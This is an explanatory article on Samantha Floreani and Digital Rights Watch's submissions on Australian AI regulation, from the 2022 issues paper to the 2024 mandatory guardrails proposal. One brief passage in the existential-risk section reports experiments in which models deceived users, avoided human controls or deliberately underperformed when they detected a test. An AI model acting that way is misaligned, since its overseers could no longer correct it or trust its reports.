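# Samantha Floreani on AI regulation in Australia and the mandatory guardrails proposal

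## Samantha Floreani, Digital Rights Watch and Australia's AI rules before the 2023 consultation

Samantha Floreani is an Australian digital rights advocate and writer who led policy work at Digital Rights Watch (DRW), a charity that campaigns for human rights in digital life. Floreani was the named contact on DRW's submissions about artificial intelligence (AI) in April 2022, July 2023 and May 2024, as the federal government moved towards binding AI rules. The government opened a consultation called "Safe and responsible AI in Australia" in June 2023. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", which were duties such as testing and record-keeping for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. It dropped the proposal in 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing law.

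### Floreani's career

Floreani came to AI policy from privacy work. According to *Samantha Floreani*, a biography on the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) website, they worked as a specialist at the consultancy Salinger Privacy and as a senior policy analyst at the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator. They also sat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation and ran programs at Code Like a Girl, which teaches technology skills to women and non-binary people.

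Floreani joined Digital Rights Watch (DRW) as Campaigns Officer in May 2020, according to *PEEOPLE UPDATES*, a page of DRW's annual report for that year. By April 2022 they were Program Lead, the title beside their name in DRW's *Submission to the Digital Technology Taskforce on the Issues Paper* (2022). They still held that post when they gave a conference talk to programmers, *Digital Rights / Digital Wrongs* (2023). They had become Head of Policy by 17 May 2024, the date of DRW's *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

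Floreani left within the following two years. A mid-2026 presenter biography, Triple R's *Samantha Floreani*, calls them DRW's past Head of Policy, and Digital Rights Watch's *Our people* now gives that title to Tom Sulston, one of the charity's co-founders. Floreani may have left as early as late 2024, because the contact on Digital Rights Watch's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 [Provisions] Submission 22* (2024) was the chair, Elizabeth O'Shea. This is weak evidence, since a chair can be the contact for a submission whoever runs policy. But the government published its guardrails proposal in September 2024, during the period in which Floreani may have left, so DRW's statements from then on should be linked to Floreani more cautiously than earlier ones.

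Their other work is academic and journalistic. Floreani is a doctoral researcher at Monash University, with a thesis titled "The political economy of real estate technologies and housing injustice in Australia" (ADM+S Centre, *Samantha Floreani*). The ADM+S Centre studies automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. For the thesis, Floreani interviews renters for about an hour each and asks them to demonstrate a rental app or website (ADM+S Centre, *How is rental tech changing the way we rent?*, 2025). One of the two thesis supervisors, Mark Andrejevic, is also on DRW's board. Floreani, Humphry and colleagues' research report *Implications of tenant data collection in housing* examines how property technology gathers tenants' personal information and whether existing law is fit to deal with it.

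Floreani also hosts *Byte Into IT*, a technology program on the Melbourne community station Triple R, and publishes essays under their own name. Floreani's author page at the literary magazine *Kill Your Darlings* uses the pronoun "their" and lists work in *Overland*, *Meanjin* and the *Guardian*.

### Digital Rights Watch and the work of a submission

Digital Rights Watch (DRW) was founded in 2016. It is an incorporated association in Victoria and a registered charity that works nationally. Its *Our Vision* describes digital rights as human rights "which see their expression online". DRW is small, and its current people page lists seven board members and two other staff. Much of its limited influence therefore comes from written arguments to government.

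People and organisations usually respond to government consultations through submissions. A department or parliamentary committee publishes a paper or terms of reference, sets a deadline and invites anyone interested to reply, and companies, unions, academics, charities and private citizens all do. In its 2022 paper *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told contributors that it might publish all or part of their submissions, taking into account their wishes about anonymity, and might pass them to state governments. A government does not have to follow a submission or explain why it has not. In late 2024, Digital Rights Watch called the Senate inquiry into a minimum age for social media a "sham consultation".

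A submission states the position of the organisation that sends it, even when one person is the named contact and probably did much of the drafting. In *Submission*, a short post on DRW's website, Floreani (2022) introduced the reply to the 2022 issues paper with the words "Digital Rights Watch responded", though their own name appeared at the top of the post and at the end of the document. The document uses "we" and "DRW" throughout. Whole passages recur almost word for word in 2022, 2023 and 2024, as is typical when an institution reuses a settled position.

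Digital Rights Watch (2023) lists DRW's activity on rental technology, including the charity's recommendations to government and an October 2022 *Guardian* article, signed by Floreani, on the danger of a data breach at a real estate agency. The signed article is stronger evidence of Floreani's views than the recommendations, which set out DRW's position while Floreani worked there. As policy lead, Floreani probably agreed with most of them. Statements by DRW's chair or a later Head of Policy are evidence only of DRW's views.

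### The rules in force in mid-2023

Australia had no statute written for AI. What it had was the AI Ethics Framework of 2019, with eight principles that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set out in its 2022 paper:

- AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
- They should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- They should be fair and should not discriminate unfairly.
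- They should uphold privacy and keep data secure.
- They should work reliably, for the purpose intended.
- People should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them.
- People should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- Identifiable people should be accountable for each phase of a system's life.

Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles were voluntary. A bank that gave customers no way to contest an automated refusal would have fallen short of the seventh principle, but no authority could have penalised it for that. Digital Rights Watch judged the principles ineffective in its 2023 submission.

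General laws already covered some uses of AI. A spokesperson for Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, told the technology news site Information Age in 2023 that AI was "not an unregulated area", and pointed to copyright, privacy and consumer protection law. Discrimination law also applied, as did administrative law, which holds government decision-makers to account. If a government computer refused someone a payment, that person had the same right of review, if any, as someone refused by an official.

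The spokesperson was right up to a point, but existing law left gaps. The Privacy Act exempted most small businesses, and Digital Rights Watch said about two thirds of real estate agents fell outside it, so many of the firms that collect renters' documents did not have to follow the Act's principles. No federal law dealt specifically with facial recognition. Australia also had no federal human rights act, although Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory had passed their own. O'Shea, on becoming chair of Digital Rights Watch in 2020, called Australia the only developed country without a bill of rights. A person harmed by an automated system therefore had to complain under a law that Parliament had written for another purpose.

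### Four ways to regulate

The debate over how to respond to this is both about who should write and enforce the rules and about what those rules should be based on.

Under self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and no authority enforces them. Digital Rights Watch used Australia's voluntary misinformation code for digital platforms as an example in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023), noting criticism that the code had not dealt effectively with the problem. Self-regulation appeals to governments because it is quick and inexpensive. The objection concerns the industry's motives. Dana McKay, a computing lecturer at RMIT University, told Information Age that "self-regulatory is synonymous with self-interest".

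Co-regulation adds a statute and a regulator. Industry drafts a code, which the regulator registers and can then enforce, as with the Online Safety Act codes on harmful online material. Digital Rights Watch also had reservations about this model. It considered the process slow and thought it gave industry and the regulator considerable power. It was also concerned that codes could impose requirements beyond the original Act without the public debate or human rights scrutiny that a bill receives in Parliament.

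Risk-based regulation, by contrast, concerns the content of the rules, which impose stricter duties the more harm a system could do. The standard example is the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in mid-2023. It would ban a few uses outright, including social scoring by governments, and put strict obligations on AI used in areas such as education, policing and managing employees. Most other software would face few obligations or none.

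Rights-based regulation starts with the people affected, limiting what others may do to them and giving them remedies. For example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to object to certain automated decisions, learn something about how the system works and have a human review the result.

Suppose a letting agent uses software to rank rental applicants. A risk-based law might require the maker to test the software for discrimination before selling it, but this depends on somebody putting the software in the right risk class, and a rejected applicant might never hear of the test. A rights-based law would let that applicant demand an explanation and a review. It relies on individuals to complain, which they can do only if they know that software was involved and have the time to pursue it. A law can combine the two approaches, and Digital Rights Watch told the Senate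 committee in May 2024 that the better model would regulate through both risk and human rights.

### The 2022 issues paper and DRW's reply

The federal government was already considering these choices a year before the 2023 consultation. In March 2022 the Morrison government's Digital Technology Taskforce, part of the prime minister's department, asked for views on regulating AI and automated decision-making (ADM). Jane Hume, the minister for the digital economy, announced the request in the Australian Treasury's *Have your say on Australia's digital economy regulation settings* (2022). She said AI could add more than $20 trillion to the global economy by 2030 and warned that outdated regulation might make Australia miss the benefits.

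The issues paper took the same approach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wanted Australia among the world's top ten digital economies by 2030 and treated unclear or overlapping law as an obstacle. The paper's three examples of government automation were all successes: passport gates at airports, faster tax refunds and cameras that catch drivers using their phones. Of its ten questions, the first four concerned barriers to adoption and ways to promote it, and the sixth asked how regulators could support adoption. Three dealt directly with harm, asking whether new rules or guidance should reduce risks, whether automation would hurt vulnerable groups, and where AI or automated decision-making might be inappropriate.

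DRW replied on 22 April. It complained mainly that the paper concentrated on "reducing regulatory barriers for economic gain" without due regard to people's rights, safety and wellbeing. Digital Rights Watch countered the department's three successes with Robodebt, the federal scheme that used automated income calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. It also cited COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. DRW summarised the evidence on COMPAS loosely, writing that the tool inaccurately predicted Black defendants to be twice as likely to reoffend as white ones. The ProPublica investigation in its footnote does support DRW's point about unequal error, but it found that Black defendants who did *not* reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a high-risk score.

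The seven recommendations drew on both rights and risk. DRW asked that:

1. any regulation put human rights, safety and wellbeing first;
2. Parliament create a federal right to privacy;
3. government use privacy law to limit what AI systems may do with personal information;
4. government investigate automation and surveillance at work;
5. people gain rights to opt out of automated decisions by government agencies, to appeal against them and to receive a plain explanation;
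6. organisations that propose to use AI in high-risk areas carry out an impact assessment, an audit and an evaluation;
7. government ban facial recognition and other biometric surveillance until robust protections exist.

For the sixth, DRW proposed a test for "high risk" based on whether a system operates in a critical sector such as health, housing or policing, how serious and widespread its effects are, whether it uses sensitive data, and whether its decisions would harm vulnerable or marginalised groups. On work, DRW argued that automation often makes jobs more intense and increases surveillance of workers, whereas the department had written mainly about productivity and new jobs.

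DRW's complaint about emphasis seems fair, and the balance of the questions supports it. But the department had not ignored harm. It gave sections to bias, transparency, privacy and the limits of machine discretion, and it said that automated government decisions must be explainable. DRW was least fair on bias. It quoted the department's remark that a machine "can only reflect the inputs provided by human users" and objected that this left out prejudice in historical data, but the next sentences of the issues paper said that machines can acquire society's biases as they learn. The two differed more deeply over the purpose of regulation. The department valued public trust largely because it would speed up adoption. DRW accepted that good rules would build trust and could help innovation, but it wanted them because people had a claim to protection whether or not the technology spread faster.

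The consultation closed on 20 May 2022, the day before the election that brought Labor to power, and responsibility for digital economy policy passed to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July, according to the department's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022). The taskforce had planned a discussion paper for the second half of 2022. The department opened its own consultation in June 2023, and Digital Rights Watch welcomed the attention it now gave to responsibility and safeguards.

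## The 2023 submission: against voluntary codes and for a law built on human rights

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) opened "Safe and responsible AI in Australia" for comment on 1 June. It asked what more government should do about AI, and whether to use voluntary tools, enforceable law or both. DRW replied on 26 July, the original deadline, which the department extended to 4 August. Floreani, then Program Lead, was the named contact. On 14 August Floreani posted the submission on DRW's website with an eight-point summary, again in the organisation's voice ("we support", "we don't trust").

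### The discussion paper and its risk table

The department asked 20 questions and listed many options. According to Mellis and Thomas (2023) in *An AI balancing act*, these ranged from public education and technical standards, through industry codes, to new legislation and outright bans. The department committed to none of them, but it did offer a draft risk-based approach in a table known as Box 4, with three levels of risk and heavier duties at each level. *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, gives the levels as follows.

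| Level | Expected impact | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, chess programs, customer-service chatbots | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit checks on business borrowers, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management |
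| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | Impact assessment with review by outside experts, published explanations, further risk management |

Each organisation would have decided for itself which level its system belonged to. Software that ranks rental applicants would probably have been classed as medium-level, along with credit checks and the hiring software that Mellis and Thomas mention, so a letting agent could have used it without outside review. The table had no level for forbidden uses, which North (2023), in *Calculated risk*, called a key difference from the European Union's draft AI Act. However, the department asked whether it should ban some applications.

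### The case against voluntary rules

Digital Rights Watch argued that Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles of 2019 were too vague for an organisation to know how to follow them. It preferred the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, which attaches suggested technical measures to each principle. Digital Rights Watch also objected that the Australian principles lacked a "stick", or penalty.

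DRW added that, according to empirical research, ethics codes have minimal impact on the engineers who develop AI. It cited Thilo Hagendorff's "The Ethics of AI Ethics" (2020), a comparison of 22 sets of guidelines. Hagendorff relied for this point on a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill. They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals. The instruction had no observed effect on their answers compared with a control group.

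This only partly supports DRW. Telling people to consider a code before they fill in a questionnaire is weak exposure, and a sample of 168 could miss a small effect. The code also covered computing in general, not AI specifically. More importantly, McNamara and colleagues did not test a code with penalties, so their result does not show whether binding rules would work better. It is evidence against expecting published principles alone to change what developers do, and Australia had done little more than publish principles.

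The misinformation code, DRW's Australian example, is better evidence about companies. Reset.Tech Australia, a campaign group, counted eight signatories, including Google, Meta and TikTok, in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023). Telegram and BitChute, which it described as known channels for misinformation, had not signed. A voluntary code can therefore miss the firms that most need it. The count does not show how well the signatories behaved, but the federal government had by then proposed new powers for the media regulator, and Reset.Tech Australia argued that these would have been unnecessary if the code had worked.

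DRW conceded that voluntary measures may be effective when a company wants to prove to customers that its use of AI is trustworthy. Floreani's summary left this out and was blunter: "We don't trust AI companies to self-regulate."

### Co-regulation and the online safety codes

DRW objected that co-regulation is slow, gives power to industry and the regulator, and lacks parliamentary scrutiny. It drew all three objections from the industry codes under the Online Safety Act.

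Reset.Tech Australia described the history of those codes in more detail. Industry wrote the drafts, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, sent them back because they did not protect the community adequately. By Reset.Tech Australia's count, the commissioner accepted six codes on the second attempt, rejected two for good, and then began writing replacements. The group also cited its own December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults, in which only 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes. The poll is evidence of what the public wanted, but weak evidence of which model works.

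A defender of co-regulation could call the same events a success, since the regulator had the power to refuse weak drafts and used it. The two groups' criticisms also support different remedies. Reset.Tech Australia thought the codes too weak and wanted regulators to write them. DRW worried that codes might go too far without democratic scrutiny, and having a regulator draft them would not fix this, because that too bypasses the full parliamentary process. DRW's objection is an argument for putting the important duties in the statute itself, but Mellis and Thomas noted that industry schemes are often faster to set up and easier to change than legislation.

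In January 2024, the Australian Government was considering mandatory guardrails while also working with industry on a voluntary standard, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*.

### What was wrong with the risk table

Digital Rights Watch supported risk-based regulation in general but thought this version too crude. Its main criticism was that the table in Box 4 mixed up the risks of a technology with the risks of its use. It compared AI with cars, where the law sets safety standards for the vehicle and separately sets speed limits and forbids drunk driving. The table gave each application a single risk level, so it didn't separately account for dangers that a system poses in every use.

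DRW also doubted that anyone could assign the levels reliably in advance. A developer has to predict a system's impact to place it in the table, but systems change when they receive new data or somebody builds them into a different product. DRW asked for monitoring and repeated assessments. It also warned that harm can build up from "low risk" systems. A recommendation tool that nudges a person to spend a little more may have a trivial effect once, but a significant one over years or in online gambling. Many harmless-looking systems can also together gather a great deal of personal information.

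DRW proposed assessing context as well as predicted impact, much as it had in its 2022 test for "high risk". It now also wanted policing treated as higher risk by default. Under this approach, the rental software would have moved up a risk level because it operates in housing and uses personal information.

Other respondents shared some of these doubts. The ADM+S Centre's *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) gave the approach only "qualified support". Reset.Tech Australia warned that loose criteria would tempt companies to understate their risks. The Gradient Institute, a responsible AI research body, reached a different conclusion from DRW. It thought the general approach would manage the risks of particular applications badly, and wanted existing sector laws to deal with those risks. It also wanted new rules for the most capable "frontier" models,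 whose dangers it said the department had not acknowledged.

DRW recommended a law in line with the EU's AI Act, partly for consistency. Companies that face many conflicting rules, it argued, often pick one country's law as a baseline and accept that they will break others. But the EU's law is itself a risk-based scheme, so DRW's criticisms apply to it too, though with less force:

- **Technology and use.** The EU draft mostly classified systems by purpose, as Box 4 did. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, the general systems on which others build applications. That goes some way towards separate rules for the car and the driver.
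- **Foresight.** The draft listed high-risk uses in an annex that the European Commission could extend, and it required providers to monitor systems after sale and to assess them again after substantial changes. Lawmakers still had to foresee which areas would be dangerous.
- **Accumulation.** The draft barely touched this. As North explained, systems that pose minimal risk would have no mandatory obligations, however many of them a person meets in a day.

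An Australian copy would thus have improved on Box 4 but barely addressed DRW's objection about accumulated harm. DRW proposed to deal with that harm mostly through privacy law.

### The demands

The submission's recommendations went well beyond AI. DRW wanted the government to:

1. pass a federal Human Rights Act and a separate Charter of Digital Rights and Principles;
2. pass an AI-specific law, and strengthen privacy, copyright, defamation and consumer law alongside it;
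3. rework the risk table, with a category of prohibited practices;
4. set up a joint parliamentary committee on digital affairs;
5. reform the Privacy Act comprehensively;
6. give people the right to opt out of automated decisions, to have a decision reviewed, and to receive a plain explanation of it;
7. limit one-to-one facial recognition strictly, and ban one-to-many systems that allow real-time or mass surveillance.

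The Human Rights Act came first because it would make governments consider rights when they drafted any AI law and give people a way to seek justice when a system violated their rights. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), another digital rights group, also asked for binding rules and a prohibited category. It went further on remedies, proposing exemplary damages for people harmed by government systems.

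Digital Rights Watch (DRW) argued that because AI depends on data, a privacy law that limits data also limits AI. It cited the US Federal Trade Commission's May 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. DRW called the case a ruling, but it was a set of charges with a proposed settlement. The settlement still supported DRW's point, because it would require Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. DRW also wanted the Privacy Act to cover inferences, so that a company that infers someone's sexuality from their browsing would be treated as collecting personal data, even though it never asked for that information. Similarly, a model can discriminate by race without being given anyone's race, for instance by using postcodes that correlate with it.

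These measures would cover some "low risk" systems that an AI law leaves out, but not a harmful system that uses no personal information. DRW acknowledged that privacy law could not fix everything.

The facial recognition ban sought in 2023 targeted one-to-many systems, which search for a face among many stored ones, as when police scan a crowd. It did not target one-to-one systems, which check whether a face matches one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. In 2022 DRW had asked for a ban on biometric surveillance until protections existed. The ban proposed in 2023 was narrower and had no end date. Floreani's summary applied it to all one-to-many recognition, while the submission limited it to systems that enable real-time or mass surveillance. The summary's version would clearly cover police who compare one old photograph with a small set of mugshots, but the submission's version might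 not.

### Present harm and the COMPAS example

DRW told the department that there were more than a decade of case studies of harm from AI, so hypothetical ones were not needed. It gave the most space to COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, and repeated its loose 2022 wording about the tool's racial bias.

In 2016, ProPublica measured how often COMPAS misjudged the risk of reoffending among more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since similar shares of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to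 reoffend. Both descriptions were accurate, and researchers have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise both kinds of error and also give scores the same meaning for each group.

DRW's claim that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice experience has better support. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in 2018. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, with age, sex and criminal history but not race. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Participants averaged 62% individually and reached 67% when Dressel and Farid took the majority answer for each defendant. Among defendants who did not reoffend, participants wrongly predicted that 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants would. The figures for COMPAS on the same cases were 40%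 and 25%.

So the example still supports DRW's case well, even with the wording corrected. It also complicates the demand for a right of review, because a human reviewer who looks at the same criminal record may repeat much of the same unfairness. Besides a human reviewer, an appeal needs reasons that the defendant can dispute.

### The argument over existential risk

In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Digital Rights Watch urged the department not to let "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction" distract it. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) It argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. It also argued that AI hype, whether pessimistic or optimistic,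 benefits the companies that sell the technology. Floreani's summary kept both claims and added a warning about "regulatory capture", where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Australian academics were split on the distraction claim. In Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war*, Tim Miller said that the most powerful AI then available "predicts word sequences", and argued that comparing it with nuclear weapons distracted from the real threats of current models. Simon Goldstein, who had signed the statement, disagreed that the comparison diminished other dangers.

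Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity concerned with existential risk, replied directly in the same consultation. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity asked the government to acknowledge catastrophic risks and widen its efforts to cover present harms such as algorithmic bias, worse versions of them such as personalised scams, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs". It also asked for a legal system that held people accountable for harm caused by AI. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), an open letter that the charity supported, took the same approach, asking the minister, among other things, to address catastrophic risks "alongside other known risks".

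The evidence from 2023 makes the distraction claim look weak as a description of Australia. In Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, one campaigner complained that the department's 42-page discussion paper did not mention existential risk. The group's spokesperson, Greg Sadler, said that the minister, Ed Husic, had dismissed such worries as "darkly negative". Good Ancestors Policy feared that the government was disregarding catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit, which was close to DRW's complaint about the 2022 issues paper.

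The two groups' technical criticisms also overlapped. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), written that October for a state inquiry, proposed a "second axis" of risk for the dangers of a system itself, apart from any particular use. This is close to DRW's point about cars, though DRW was thinking of facial recognition, among other things, and Good Ancestors Policy of models that might help somebody make a pathogen.

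The claim about company interests is harder to dismiss, because firms that describe their own product as world-changing do attract investment and a say in how governments write rules. But a company's motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the warning is true. Firms seeking light regulation also seem unlikely to gain by calling their products a threat to humanity, unless they expect to shape the rules that follow. Good Ancestors Policy was asking for developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause, which would not obviously benefit those developers.

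By 2026 "speculative fiction" had become a poor description of the concern. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, quoted Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, warning that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall, a law professor, also cited experiments in which models had deceived users, avoided human controls, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. None of this was a catastrophe, but people worried about catastrophe had predicted this kind of behaviour. Present harms had also grown. Weatherall listed apps that make fake nude images, voice-cloning scams, and chatbots that had isolated teenagers. The head of Australia's new AI Safety Institute planned to work on both immediate and frontier harms, which is roughly what Good Ancestors Policy had asked for.

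## The 2024 mandatory guardrails proposal and the digital rights response

On 17 January 2024, the Australian Government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation, which had received more than 500 submissions, over 20% of them from individuals. According to the response, almost all submitters asked for action on harm from AI, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, such as an AI Act.

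The government did not choose between these in January. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said the government was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, where harm could be difficult to reverse, and would leave most low-risk uses alone. Meanwhile, it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and labels for AI-generated material, and set up an expert group to advise on the guardrails.

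### What DRW got from the interim response

| DRW's demand in 2023 | The government's position in January 2024 | Did DRW get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable rules, not just voluntary ones | Would consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Yes, in principle |
| An AI-specific law | Open to either a new law or amendments to old ones | Partly |
| A better way to rank risks | Agreed that the criteria needed more work | Partly |
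| Comprehensive privacy reform | Pointed to reforms already under way | Partly |
| Rights to opt out of automated decisions, have them reviewed and receive an explanation | Might require organisations to tell people when they use AI | Mostly not |
| A category of prohibited uses and a ban on one-to-many facial recognition | Listed bans among the suggestions in submissions, but proposed none | No |
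| A Human Rights Act and a digital rights charter | Made no commitment | No |
| A joint parliamentary committee on digital affairs | Made no commitment | No |

DRW had the most success on how to regulate AI and the least on the wider reforms it thought AI regulation needed. This is partly because an industry department ran the consultation, and a parliamentary committee was already holding a separate inquiry into human rights law. The missing bans are harder to excuse, since the department had asked about them directly.

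Digital Rights Watch also made some progress on a smaller request, its 2023 suggestion that AI providers should have to declare the data used for their models. The government now listed public reporting on training data as a possible duty. But it did not accept that talk of existential risk was a distraction, and promised to support global action on "substantial risks to humanity" from the most advanced AI as well as on more immediate harms.

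### The May 2024 Senate submission

DRW made its next submission on AI to a Senate committee on 17 May 2024, naming Floreani, by then Head of Policy, as the contact. Much of it repeated the 2023 text, including the passages on "longtermist hype" and the COMPAS reoffending tool. It added passages on online abuse and deepfakes, AI at work, and the accuracy of facial recognition. Its new arguments about enforcement and the European Union's AI Act were the most relevant to the coming guardrails.

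In 2023 Digital Rights Watch recommended a law in line with the EU's, but it later called the EU's results "mixed". It welcomed the outright bans in the EU's AI Act but objected that the Act let companies identify the risk level of their own products, excluded national security, and did not class generative models as high-risk. The last objection is a little unfair, because the Act puts separate duties on general-purpose models, with more for those that pose "systemic risk".

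DRW argued that enforcement could not rely on existing discrimination and consumer law alone, because people cannot sue over harm they cannot see. It cited Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes software that assesses families for possible child removal. Such software may discriminate across a whole population, but a single family would find this virtually impossible to prove in court. DRW therefore asked for a new regulator that could demand information, order a company to retrain an algorithm, and stop harmful uses. It also suggested standard payments for people whom an AI system treats unfairly, even when their loss is hard to measure.

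These proposals would make rights-based regulation less dependent on individual complaints. DRW also wanted the committee to go much further than the EU by treating the EU's list of high-risk technologies as a starting list of things to ban or "highly restrict". The EU allows these uses, such as software that marks exams or filters job applications, if companies meet certain duties.

### How the government proposed to define high-risk AI

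In September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the government's plan in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The department argued that existing laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and mostly bind the "deployers" who use AI in a product or service. It wanted preventive duties that would also bind the "developers" who build the AI.

The 2024 proposal dropped the 2023 risk table. Instead, an organisation would consider whether its system might harm a person's human rights, health or safety, or legal position, including access to essential services. It would also consider harm to groups, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law. It would then weigh how severe, widespread and likely the harm was, and how well any safeguards worked. In the department's view, software that judges whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, but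 software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

This was closer to what DRW had asked for in 2023, because it considered the setting and the people affected. But the department proposed to treat defence and national security separately, which DRW had opposed in May.

The department treated general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as a separate category. It proposed applying guardrails to all of them because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with such a model. It also asked whether a narrower test would be better, such as one based on the computing power used to train a model. The proposed definition covered any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, so it might have included many small models as well as the most powerful ones.

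The proposal's separate categories for uses and general-purpose models partly addressed DRW's 2023 complaint that the government had confused the risks of a technology with the risks of its use. But a face-matching system built for one purpose would still have fallen under the rules for uses, and facial recognition was one of DRW's main concerns.

The biggest problem was that organisations would apply the test to their own systems, using the principles as a guide. In January the government itself had recorded a warning in submissions that self-assessment would underestimate risk, and in May DRW had urged the Senate committee not to let industry identify its own risk level.

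The department compared AI with gene technology, which has its own safety rules. But a company generally needs a licence from a government regulator, who assesses the risk, before it can release a genetically modified crop in Australia. Under the AI proposal, a developer that wrongly decided its product was low-risk would not have kept the records or had the assessment that might expose the mistake. A regulator could still have challenged the decision later. The department asked whether people would prefer a fixed list of high-risk uses, which would have left less room for error.

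### The ten guardrails and the voluntary standard

Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that says who is responsible for what;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. secure their systems and check the quality and origin of their data;
4. test a system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can understand the system and intervene;
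6. tell people when AI informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content;
7. give people a way to challenge the system's use or results;
8. share information about the system with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records so that others can check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies that the system meets the guardrails, before release and periodically afterwards.

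Developers of general-purpose models would also have to test them for dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose this to the government.

The government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the proposal. The first nine guardrails in the two documents match, but the tenth is a conformity assessment in the proposal and engagement with the people affected by an organisation's systems in the Standard. More importantly, organisations don't have to follow the Standard, which the department presented as a way for businesses to prepare for future law.

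### An illustration: software that ranks rental applicants

Suppose a company sells software that scores rental applicants, and a letting agent shows the landlord only the five highest scores. The guardrails would have changed situations like this.

The software would very probably have been high-risk. The department gave access to housing as an example of an essential service, and said that legal effects matter especially when people cannot reasonably opt out. A score might also disadvantage applicants because of race, age or disability. If many agents used the same product, one fault could shut the same people out of many homes. A tool that only copied an applicant's details into a form would probably have been low-risk.

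A list of high-risk uses copied from the EU might have missed this software. The EU's list, as the department summarised it, includes decisions about public benefits, credit and some insurance, but not private renting. Canada's draft law covered decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, a category broad enough that it might have included the software.

The software's maker would have had to do most of the work before the first sale. It would need to record where its training data came from and check the data for bias. For example, software trained on past letting decisions could learn the prejudices of the agents who made them. The maker would then test whether the scores were accurate and fair, design the product so that staff could understand and overrule a score, and explain the product's limits to agents. The conformity assessment would come last, although the department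 had not decided whether developers could do it themselves or would need an outside assessor.

The letting agent would have to name someone to oversee the software and train staff to interpret its scores. It would have to tell applicants that it had used AI to help decide their applications, handle complaints, and give people enough information to complain effectively. It would also have to keep records and report problems to the software's maker. If the agent retrained the software on its own tenants' files, it might need a new conformity assessment.

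For a rejected applicant, this would have been a clear improvement on the 2023 table. But the applicant would have had no right to refuse the scoring. They would also have had to complain first to the agent who had rejected them, and someone else might have been living in the home by the time the agent answered.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options.

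One option was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already knew these laws, and the government could learn as it went. However, regulators might adopt the guardrails differently or not at all, and they could regulate developers only where their existing powers allowed it. This approach could easily have missed rental software, because tenancy law is mainly a state responsibility.

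A single framework Act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, but the duties would not apply until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the duties with the penalties they already have. Definitions would be consistent, but many gaps in coverage would remain.

An AI Act would apply the duties across the economy, including to developers, and an independent regulator would enforce them. Sectors with equally strong rules could be exempt. The department thought the Act would give the most consistent coverage, but warned that it could duplicate existing law and that a new regulator would take time and money to set up.

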